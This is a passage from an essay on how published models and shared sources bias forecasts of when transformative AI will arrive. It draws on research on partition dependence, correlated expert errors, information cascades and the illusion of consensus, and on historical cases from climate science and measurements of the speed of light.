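where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. At λ = 0 people report what they believe, and at λ = 1 they give every category the same probability.

Partition dependence alone cannot explain the fault-tree answers for tree A. Each pruned tree had four categories, so an equal split would give each 25%. A pull towards equal shares could therefore lower "all other problems" from the consistent 46.8% to no lower than 25%, but the students gave it 14.0% and the mechanics 21.5%. Availability is the most likely explanation for the rest of the drop.

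Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, covers some of the same ground. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. When someone unpacks a description into its parts, the parts together usually have more support than the original did. In an invented example, "computation is the main obstacle to TAI" has support of 7 and "something else is" has support of 3, so "something else" gets 30%. Once a colleague replaces "something else" with data, regulation, hardware supply and the need for a new paradigm, the four might have support of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. Together they now get 5/12, or about 42%. This fits the 1978 finding that a branch seems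 more important in two pieces.

### How the list could move a median year

Suppose a colleague asks a forecaster which obstacle to TAI will be overcome last. The numbers here are invented. She believes there is a 70% chance that it will be the cost of computation and a 30% chance that it will be something else. If it is computation, she spreads the arrival date evenly between 2030 and 2060, and if it is something else, between 2050 and 2100. Her answers lean towards equal shares, with λ = 0.5.

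| Rows on the list | Share for computation | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 100% | 2045 |
| Computation; other | 60% | 2054 |
| Computation; data; regulation; hardware supply; new paradigms | 45% | 2058 |
| Hardware prices; spending; algorithms; other | 72.5% | 2051 |
| What she believes, with no pull | 70% | 2051 |

With two rows, the equal split contributes 0.5 × 50% and her belief contributes 0.5 × 70%, so computation gets 60%. Two-thirds of that falls before 2050, which gives a 40% chance of TAI by then. The two possibilities together add 2.8 percentage points a year after 2050, so her median is about 2054. With five rows, the equal split contributes only 10%, so computation gets 45%. The chance of TAI by 2050 falls to 30%, and her median moves to about 2058.

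Her median moved by four years between those two answers, although she had learned nothing new. The longest list also produced the date furthest from her real view. The list that divides computation into three rows came closest, but only because its proportions happened to resemble hers.

The example assumes that her beliefs stay fixed. If the word "regulation" reminds her of a risk she had forgotten, some of the move to a later date is justified. Nobody could tell from her two answers alone how much of the move came from the reminder and how much from the extra rows.

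### Adding causes and multiplying quantities

The experiments are limited in what they can show about biological anchors, because a fault tree divides 100% among causes, while most of a timeline model consists of quantities that are multiplied together.

When a researcher removes a row from a fault tree, the other shares must rise to fill the gap. In a model that multiplies its factors, leaving one out is the same as setting it to 1, and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose that poor training data will raise the computation needed for TAI tenfold. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, a model without this factor gives a date about 1.8 years too early. Omitting a factor that affects growth can shift the date far more. If a chip shortage cut growth from 3.6x to 1.8x a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 47 years instead of about 22.

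The lean towards equal shares also has little effect on inputs such as the halving time of hardware prices, which don't compete with other inputs for probability. It could affect the weights on the biological anchors, which must total 100%. Cotra's list has seven rows, three of them for brain-sized networks with different horizons. Suppose a user believes that brain-sized networks deserve 50% altogether, and again let λ be 0.5. He would give Cotra's three rows about 46% in total. If she had combined them into a single row, leaving five rows on the list, he would give that row 35%.

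The last of the model's seven rows, for the possibility that none of the estimates is high enough, is the closest equivalent to "all other problems". Availability would lead users to give this row too little weight. Partition dependence would pull its weight toward an equal split, which is 14% with seven rows, and so raise it for anyone who believed the row deserved less. The experiments don't settle which effect would be larger.

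Availability should carry over more easily, since people can fail to think of an unlisted factor whether they are adding or multiplying. In the finding closest to a timeline forecast, people who saw a pruned tree thought failure less likely overall. A forecaster who sees only the obstacles related to computation might similarly underestimate the chance of a long delay. But omissions can also make a forecast too late, because lists can leave out routes to TAI. Cotra herself mentioned that many specialised systems might bring it about sooner than one giant model.

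A factor without its own row can still enter a multiplicative model through another input. A forecaster worried about export controls on chips can assume that hardware prices will fall more slowly, or set a lower ceiling on spending. The fault trees were ambiguous in the same way. The ambiguity is more useful here, but only to a forecaster who has already thought of export controls.

When TAI requires several conditions to hold at once, people also have trouble combining the probabilities. Suppose the chance that computation is affordable by 2040 is 60%, the chance that there is enough data is 80%, and the chance that no law prevents the training run is 90%. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 43%. A model that covers only computation gives 60%, and the reader has to adjust for data and law in her head. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for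 the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combined probability. A spreadsheet avoids this mistake for the factors it includes, which is an advantage over intuition.

Multiplying separate probabilities can also mislead, because one event can affect several factors. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear reactor, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. A war that disrupted chip production could raise hardware prices, reduce spending and slow research on algorithms all at once. Adding a row for each effect would not account for their common cause.

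Expertise may offer less protection here than it did for the mechanics, because they had seen many cars fail to start and nobody has seen TAI arrive. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports that partition dependence was weaker among people with more relevant experience. Its studies concerned how people divide money and choose what to consume, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities.

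### Reducing the effect

If forecasters overlook factors that a model leaves out, they should write down what could speed up or delay TAI before they open the model. They can then check their list against the model's inputs and decide how to handle any factors that are missing. The results on availability support this, but they don't show how much it would help. People may also leave the same things off their own lists, particularly if they have all read the same reports, so it would be better to combine lists from people with different backgrounds.

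Another option is to ask for probabilities under several different lists and average the answers. In the invented example, the forecaster gave an alternative to computation 60%, 45% and 72.5% under the three lists that included one. The average is about 59%, well below the forecaster's belief of 70%. Averaging makes the result depend less on one author's choice of rows, but each list pulls the answers towards equal shares in its own way, and these effects may not cancel out.

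If the linear formula holds, two lists are enough to estimate the pull toward an equal split and remove it. Going from two rows to five lowered the equal share for computation by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. Her answer fell by 15 points, which implies λ = 0.5. The equal split therefore contributed 25 points to her first answer of 60%. Subtracting those points leaves 35%, and dividing by 0.5 gives her belief of 70%. However, she might remember her first answer and try to be consistent, or the longer list might change her beliefs, and either would make the calculation wrong.

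For dates, subtraction offers a simpler correction. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* deals with reducing partition dependence in quantities such as years, and its linear model shows why subtraction should help. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance of TAI by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 70% by 2060. If a colleague asks about each date separately, with only "by then" and "later" as options, a λ of 0.5 turns these into 35%, 50% and 60%. The differences are 15 points for the 2040s and 10 for the 2050s. These are half the true differences of 30 and 20, but their ratio is correct because the equal split contributes the same 25 points to every answer, and subtracting one answer from another removes them.

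Adding more rows can create a new error. Suppose an author lists ten conditions for TAI that are all practically certain to hold, and a cautious forecaster gives each one 95%. Multiplying these probabilities as if the conditions were independent gives only a 60% chance that all ten hold.

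## How much agreement counts when forecasters share a source

A shared model distorts individual forecasts and also makes agreement between forecasters weaker evidence. Given some assumptions about the forecasters' errors, we can use probability theory to calculate how much weaker.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose n forecasters each name a year for TAI, and each answer is the true year plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is then n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

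variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. A correlated group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller independent group, whose size is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 forecasters with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more forecasters can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

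| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 20 years, the error of a 20-person average has a standard deviation of 4.5 years when the forecasters are independent, but 14.5 years when their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Adding 80 more forecasters with the same correlation only reduces it to 14.2 years. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original 20 helps more, if the outsider's errors are unrelated to the group's. The standard deviation falls to 13.8 years with a simple average of all 21 forecasts, and to 11.7 years if the outsider's forecast gets the best weight, about a third.

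In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu recount a related point from Hogarth (1978), that an additional expert is more valuable if she lowers the average correlation in the group. The people with the best individual records therefore don't always make the best panel.

### Measuring the correlation

Broomell and Budescu list high correlations from several fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of economic modelling found values between 0.82 and 0.96. These values shouldn't be used for ρ in the formula, because they are correlations between opinions, and ρ is a correlation between errors. Two good thermometers agree from day to day because both follow the temperature, but their errors may still be unrelated.

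Researchers can measure correlated errors only on questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002) used such questions from 28 expert panels in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*. They recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then correlated these results across experts. In a panel of eight experts on dispersion, from a joint European and American nuclear risk study, the average correlation was 0.55, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. Among five property investment managers, the correlation was 0.32, equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts. These figures are rough because the method doesn't account for the size of the errors.

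Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they detected dependence more often in panels that had answered more test questions, so some of the other panels may have had too few questions to reveal it. Cooke (2025) later studied similar data in *Wisdom or Madness* and concluded that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

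Nobody can measure ρ for timelines this way before TAI arrives. The best substitute is to work out what correlation a shared model would produce.

### Counting one model several times

Suppose each forecaster gives the model a weight of w and her own judgement a weight of 1 − w. As in the earlier example about justified updating, m is the standard deviation of the model's error and s that of her own. If the forecasters' own errors are independent of each other and of the model's, then

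ρ = w²m² / (w²m² + (1 − w)²s²)

If m and s are both 20 years, the best weight for each forecaster is 0.5, which makes ρ 0.5. Forecasts can therefore become highly correlated without any bias, because each forecaster makes sensible use of the same model.

This can make a group less accurate even though it helps every member. With 20 such forecasters, consulting the model lowers each person's standard deviation from 20 years to 14.1. But it raises the standard deviation of the group's average from 4.5 years to 10.2, because the model's error is now in all 20 forecasts and doesn't average out. Combining the original judgements and counting the model once, with the appropriate weight, would give a standard deviation of 4.4 years.

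That example overstates how independent the forecasters' own judgements are, since people who work on AI read the same papers and watch the same companies. If their own errors already had a correlation of about 0.3, consulting the model would not change the accuracy of the group's average, and if the correlation were higher, consulting it would make the average more accurate. Whether a shared model makes the group less accurate therefore depends on how independent the forecasters' judgements were before they consulted it.

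The double counting gets worse when forecasters who have used the model also learn from each other. Suppose a forecaster would have said 2072 on her own, but the model gives 2052, so she moves halfway, to 2062. Her four colleagues would have said 2062, 2068, 2076 and 2082 on their own. They also move halfway to the model and publish 2057, 2060, 2064 and 2067. She averages all five published forecasts and gets 2062 again, which seems reassuring.

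If all six sources (the five people and the model) are equally accurate and independent, each should get one-sixth of the weight, which gives an answer of about 2069. Her average instead gives the model half the weight and each person a tenth. She will also be too confident if she treats the five forecasts as independent, because she will expect a standard deviation of 6.3 years when the true figure is 11. If she then averages her colleagues' average with the model's forecast, she will get 2057 and give the model three-quarters of the weight, while thinking she has used it only once.

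She could undo this if she knew how her colleagues had reached their dates. Doubling 2057 and subtracting 2052 recovers the first colleague's own judgement of 2062. Forecasters could make this calculation unnecessary by publishing two dates, one from before they considered the model and one from after. Without such information, she has to estimate how much their evidence overlaps. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats this problem formally, for a person combining the opinions of experts who she believes share information.

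### Information cascades

Forecasters can also come to agree without a shared model if each learns from those who spoke earlier. Two 1992 economics papers describe how this happens: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Banerjee gave the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. The information they share slightly favours restaurant A, but each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. That cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the shared information and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice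 and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although nearly all the private tips favoured B.

The model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors doesn't need an initial preference. To apply it to timelines, suppose TAI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2050, and each forecaster has a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time. The forecasters take turns announcing "before" or "after". Each hears the earlier announcements but not the others' hints.

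1. Anna's hint points to "before", so she announces "before".
2. If Ben's hint agrees with Anna's, he announces the same. If it points to "after", the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose he announces "before".
3. Chloe's hint points to "after". Anna's announcement doubles the odds of "before". Ben's multiplies them by only 1.25, because he may have tossed a coin. Chloe's own hint halves them. The odds are therefore 1.25 to 1 in favour of "before", a probability of about 56%, so she announces "before" against her own hint.
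4. Dev knows that Chloe would have announced "before" whatever her hint was. He learns nothing from her, faces the same odds that she did, and makes the same announcement. So does everyone after him.

If Anna and Ben had disagreed, their announcements would have cancelled out and Chloe would have had only her own hint to go on. In the long run, a group like this settles on the wrong answer 29% of the time. That is only slightly better than a single forecaster relying on her own hint, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people had all revealed their hints, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

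The information in this example disappears because the announcements are too crude to convey it, even though nobody is biased or careless. If Ben had a contrary hint and could announce "50%" instead of tossing a coin, Chloe would know that the first two hints had cancelled out, and she would use her own. Forecasters who publish full probability distributions and explain their reasoning are therefore less prone to cascades than those who give only a median year. Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed. People who understand how little evidence lies behind the agreement should change their minds when even a modest amount of new public evidence contradicts it.

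### When forecasters should converge

Forecasters should still use a good model, even if it makes their forecasts less independent. Suppose a model's error has a standard deviation of 5 years, and each forecaster's own error has one of 20. Each forecaster should then give the model 94% of the weight. Their dates would differ by only a year or two, and the effective number of forecasters would be barely above one. They would still be right to converge, because each person's standard deviation would fall from 20 years to about 5. An observer should trust their date about as much as she trusts the model, and should not become more confident when a twentieth person repeats it.

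Agreement can also be evidence that the model is sound, if people have checked it. Suppose a timeline model has a 30% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each reviewer would notice such a mistake 40% of the time. If ten reviewers work independently and none finds a serious mistake, the chance that the model contains one falls to about 0.3%. But the reviewers may have similar training and share blind spots. If half of all serious mistakes would escape every reviewer, and each reviewer would notice any other serious mistake 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. If the ten people endorsed the model out of deference, the chance stays at 30%.

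### Whether people discount repeated sources

People treat agreement as a sign of accuracy even when they know nothing else about a group. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments in which 1,197 British participants judged informants to be more accurate and more competent when the informants agreed with each other. This effect was weaker when the informants were systematically biased. A harder test is whether people notice that several informants have repeated one source.

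Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018), in *Any consensus will do*, tested this with 240 American adults. Two groups read five invented news articles about the Japanese economy, four of which predicted that it would continue to improve. Those four articles each cited a different expert in one group and all cited the same expert in the other. A third group, the no-consensus condition, read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

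Ratings were 15 points higher with four experts than in the no-consensus condition, and 13 points higher when four articles cited the same expert. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had generally noticed who the sources were. When the researchers excluded those who were worst at identifying them, the increase with the repeated expert grew from 13 to 16 points.

The journal version, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, includes the same first experiment, so the two papers do not count as separate confirmations of it. It also has four others, each again with 240 people. (The researchers call agreement that comes from one source "false consensus", which is different from the false-consensus effect.)

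| Experiment | Four sources, compared with no consensus | One source repeated, compared with no consensus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 | 2 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 | 1 |
| 3. As 1, but participants identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 | 3 |
| 4. As 1, for people who had just said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 | 6 |
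| 5. News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 | 19 |

In the second experiment, people who read four essays in favour of the tax were more confident than those who read one, although all of these essays contained the same six facts. In the fourth experiment, only half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than a shared one, and even they showed no statistically significant preference for separate sources in their ratings.

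These results rule out full discounting of claims about the economy, but not partial discounting. Judging from the test statistics, the gap in each of the first three experiments has a standard error of about 3 points. Together, the three are compatible with a true gap of 5 or 6 points, which would mean people remove up to about 40% of the boost from a repeated source. The fourth experiment had only about 40 people in each group after the researchers excluded those with other views, far too few to show that a gap of 6 points was due to chance. Yousif and colleagues also found signs of partial discounting in the third experiment after they excluded the most extreme ratings.

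People did much better when the question was whether there was a bear on a school campus. The articles cited students who claimed that there was or wasn't, and participants removed most of the boost when four articles cited the same student. This shows that people don't simply count articles. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly. The date of TAI is such a claim, more like the future of Japan's economy than the presence of a bear.

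It could also be reasonable not to discount a repeated source. If four journalists all quote the same economist, she may be the best one to ask. And a reader who sees four different economists cited cannot be sure they used different data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this second explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). When it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent, participants showed the illusion. When the researchers made clear that they were, participants gave more weight to the separate sources than to the repeated one. People can therefore discount a repeated source, but they may need someone to tell them where the evidence came from.

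People also differ a great deal in how they respond to shared and independent sources. *How convincing is a crowd?* (Alister and colleagues, 2025) used mock social media posts about a variety of claims. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues) reports that participants in that study slightly preferred independent sources overall, but only 23% did so consistently. A conference abstract about a similar experiment, *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, gives a possible reason for the small average. About a third of participants responded to whether sources were independent, but a quarter of those favored the shared source, by just as much as the others favored independent ones. These opposite reactions would partly cancel out in an average.

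The effect of repeating one source may also wear off. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more posts on one side, in batches of three. The nine posts cited either different experts or the same expert each time. After the first batch, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising for people who saw new experts and levelled off for those who saw the same one. The pattern held in two experiments with 278 participants in total, one using nine posts in favour and the other nine against. Both experiments covered only this topic, on which most people don't have strong views.

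FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of the 2019 paper. The failure is hard to interpret because the entry doesn't identify which of the five experiments the replication repeated or how the result differed. If participants trusted the separate sources more than the repeated one, the failure would be good news, since it would mean that people do discount repeated sources. If neither kind of consensus affected their confidence, the failure would cast doubt on the method and show nothing about discounting.

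The replication is also weak evidence in either case. It is one of 176 replications by Stanford graduate students that Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) collected in *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates*. The students had ten weeks and small budgets, and their median sample was 86% of the original size. Raters scored the replications 49% successful on average, but only 36% where the original study compared separate groups of people, as Yousif and colleagues did. A failure was therefore quite likely even if the original result was sound.

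The most important difference between these experiments and discussions of timelines is that every article, essay or post in the experiments named its source. A colleague who says "around 2050" at lunch usually doesn't mention where the date came from, and a median on a forecasting site has no citations. Participants often failed to fully discount repeated claims even when they could see that the same source was named each time. People who discuss timelines would first have to find out that the estimates share a source. However, many of them know about the danger of shared sources and have a professional interest in avoiding it, unlike the participants in these studies.

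### Groups that see each other's estimates

Participants in the experiments on repeated sources judged a fixed set of claims, but forecasters in a real debate also revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing studied this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as crime figures for Switzerland. Each student estimated the same quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw everyone's estimates, only the group's average, or nothing, depending on the condition.

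When students saw other people's estimates, their own became more alike, but the group's estimate did not become correspondingly more accurate. Lorenz and his co-authors pointed out that this can mislead an outsider who uses the range of opinions to judge where the truth lies, because the true value became more likely to be near the edge of the range or outside it. The students also became more confident as their estimates converged. Someone who reads a list of timelines between 2045 and 2060 could likewise trust that range too much if the forecasters had all seen each other's dates.

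In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola challenged the idea that social influence generally makes group estimates less accurate. Online participants in groups of 40 each made an estimate and then revised it twice. In decentralised groups, each person saw the estimates of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In centralised groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. In control groups, no one saw anyone else's estimate.

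In the decentralised groups, estimates became more similar and the group's average became more accurate. The average improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. If everyone had moved equally towards everyone else, the average would have stayed the same. Suppose the true value is 100, and two people start at 90 and 150, with an average of 120. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, they end at 96 and 120. Their average is now 108, much closer to the true value.

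In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's estimate, so it became more accurate only when that estimate lay in the direction of the truth. If the true value is 100 and the group starts with an average of 120, a central person at 110 will improve the average, and one at 140 will make it worse.

A timeline report that everyone reads is in a similar position to the central participants. If forecasters learn mostly from the report and seldom from each other, their average date will tend to move towards the report's, whether or not that makes it more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because those participants had no special knowledge and passed on only a number, whereas Cotra published a long argument that readers could examine and dispute. The network is also less centralised if her critics are widely read.

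However, more discussion among TAI forecasters would not necessarily help them as it helped the decentralised groups. Those groups improved because the people who stuck to their estimates tended to be right. TAI forecasters may stick to theirs only because they have published a date and don't want to retract it.

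## Reference numbers in climate science, physics and risk analysis

No experiment has tested how a published timeline model affects forecasters, but scientists in other fields have worked with influential numbers for decades. Climate scientists kept the same estimated range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide for most of forty years. Before and during the Second World War, physicists published values for the speed of light that agreed closely with each other and were all too low.

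These histories have no control group. They can show that a reference number persisted, but not that psychology was the cause. A number can also persist because everyone relies on the same faulty input, because changing it would be inconvenient, or because the evidence hasn't changed. People remember these cases because the number persisted, so the cases are a poor guide to how often reference numbers persist.

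### Forty years of 1.5 to 4.5°C

Climate sensitivity is how much the world eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first modern estimate in 1979. As Gavin Schmidt (2006) recounts in *Climate sensitivity*, Charney had results from two climate models, 2°C and 4°C. He averaged them to get 3°C, then extended the range by half a degree at each end, to 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, still used that range in 2001.

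In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device". They meant a fixed point, rather than a numerical anchor, that let modellers, other scientists and governments work together without agreeing on exactly what it was. They argued that climate science had changed enormously in two decades and that scientists had kept the numbers the same by changing what the numbers meant.

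Lahn's *Boundary Objects* traces one of these changes. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and seeing how much the temperature rose. When they had to explain their results to policymakers, they began to use it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. By 1995, when the IPCC's chair presented the range to governments at the first UN climate conference, people were treating sensitivity as a property of the real climate, and scientists then came under pressure to measure it.

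The meaning of the range changed too. Charney's group gave 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which in statistics means that the range covers the middle 50% of the probability. In 2013 the IPCC called the same range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve centred on 3°C, the chance of more than 6°C is about 9% when the range covers 50% of the probability and about 3% when it covers 66%. A reader who assumed the range covered 90% would put the chance at 0.05%.

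In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC lowered the best estimate to 2.5°C and left both ends of the range unchanged. The models it reviewed gave results from 1.9°C to 5.2°C, and it concluded that these did not justify changing the accepted range. It asked whether the evidence was strong enough to move an existing number, rather than what range it would have chosen without one.

But perhaps the evidence was too weak to change the range. Schmidt noted in 2006 that individual studies, using a variety of methods, had generally done little better than Charney. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* reports a related explanation, that as scientists learned more about sensitivity, they also found more ways they could be wrong, and the two largely cancelled out. If so, the 1979 range was too narrow for what was known then, and later evidence gradually justified it.

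The IPCC also changed the range. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013 after studies of observed warming had pointed to lower values. Those studies are sufficient reason for the return, though we would also expect a return to exactly the old figure if people were anchored to it.

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith came close to asking scientists what they thought in private. They interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists separately and recorded their probabilities for several quantities. They found more disagreement than consensus documents usually conveyed, except about climate sensitivity, so the committees were probably not hiding a large private disagreement about its range. However, all 16 scientists had known Charney's numbers for years, so their private views could also have come from those numbers.

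The range finally narrowed after an international team spent four years combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual processes such as changes in cloud cover, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past (described in Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020). The team put the chance of a sensitivity below 2°C at less than 5%, and the chance of one above 4.5°C at 6–18%. In 2021 the IPCC used the same kinds of evidence and gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C, half as wide as Charney's.

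Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Scientists studying past climates have to reconstruct both the temperatures and the causes of the change, such as greenhouse gas levels and ice sheet size (RealClimate, 2020). Errors in those reconstructions have little to do with errors in cloud physics, so combining the evidence helps. If each source alone gave a range 3°C wide, combining four sources with independent errors would narrow it to 1.5°C. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the four would be worth only about two independent sources, and the range would narrow to about 2.1°C.

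This history suggests that the numbers lasted mainly because the evidence was weak, since they changed once scientists had good enough evidence. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the same as Charney's, so a number can last for decades and still be about right. But weak evidence doesn't explain why the meaning of the range kept changing, and this change in meaning may be the closer parallel with AI timelines. Someone who repeats "2050" from Cotra's report might mean a median, a most likely date or a date by which TAI is nearly certain.

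Consensus numbers can also leave out a factor that scientists cannot yet model. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18–59 cm of sea-level rise by the 2090s, excluding any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets. Although the IPCC stated this exclusion explicitly, *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then became anchored in policymakers' minds. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes a similar complaint from the climate scientist James Hansen, who thought the need for agreement had led the IPCC to discount emerging work on ice sheets. Neither complaint included a measurement of what policymakers believed, but both identify a cause that doesn't require any individual to be biased. A committee can agree most easily on the part of a problem that everyone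 already knows how to calculate.

### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

Climate modellers compare their results by running the same scenarios. From about 2010 they used four Representative Concentration Pathways, the highest of which was RCP8.5, named for its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. Its developers described it as a scenario of comparatively high emissions. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of making no concerted effort to cut emissions.

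Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop treating RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, as the most likely outcome. They objected partly because it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, when the world was moving away from coal.

Researchers had practical reasons to keep using the scenario. To show what climate policy could prevent, they needed a scenario with little such policy, and the highest of the four available pathways was the obvious choice. Strong warming is also easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. And once hundreds of studies had used RCP8.5, later researchers had to use it too if they wanted to compare results. They could use it for these reasons without believing that it was likely. The mistake came with the label, which readers who had never seen the assumptions about coal could easily take literally.

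Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They calculated that total emissions to date were within 1% of the scenario's, and that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics replied that, by the same test, two of the newer, lower-emissions scenarios matched near-term emissions much better than the new version of RCP8.5.

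The 1% match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The four pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a close fit over the first fifteen years does little to identify which one the world will follow to 2100. The comparison through mid-century is more informative, but it depends on emissions forecasts, and the two sides disagreed about those.

Other replies addressed how much the dispute mattered. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the change would be very substantive. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. That is a reason to be careful about how people use a correction, but it does not affect whether the correction is right.

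The IPCC then adopted a newer set of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, for its sixth assessment (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Several of these scenarios assume no new climate policy, so researchers no longer had to use the most extreme scenario to represent such a future.

Quoting the aggressive version of Cotra's model as her forecast would be the same kind of error as presenting RCP8.5 as the expected future. Lahn gives another example of a lost caveat. In 1990 the IPCC offered three time periods, as candidates for discussion, for comparing the warming effects of greenhouse gases. Negotiators soon treated the resulting measure as an unambiguous fact and used it to calculate how much each country could emit.

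Lahn also describes how a shared number can shape its critics' arguments. Developing countries and activists who thought that a limit of 2°C of warming was unsafe asked for 1.5°C or 1°C, and did not object to organising the debate around a temperature limit. Their proposals widened the range of positions without adding much to the range of reasons.

### Measurements that agreed too well

Physicists eventually learn the right answer, so they can check their reference numbers in a way that nobody can check a timeline. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed historical measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light, and found that the stated errors were consistently too small. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the one-standard-deviation error bars on the recommended speed of light did not include today's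 value, according to the US Climate Change Science Program's draft *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008).

Henrion and Fischhoff compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found the same problem beyond old physics, in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. Under a normal curve, disagreements of five standard deviations should occur in less than one in a million comparisons. They were up to 100,000 times as common as that, occurring in up to around 6% of comparisons.

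The measurements of the speed of light had a second fault. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists the main values, shown here with their difference from the modern figure of 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Measurement | Speed (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
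| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
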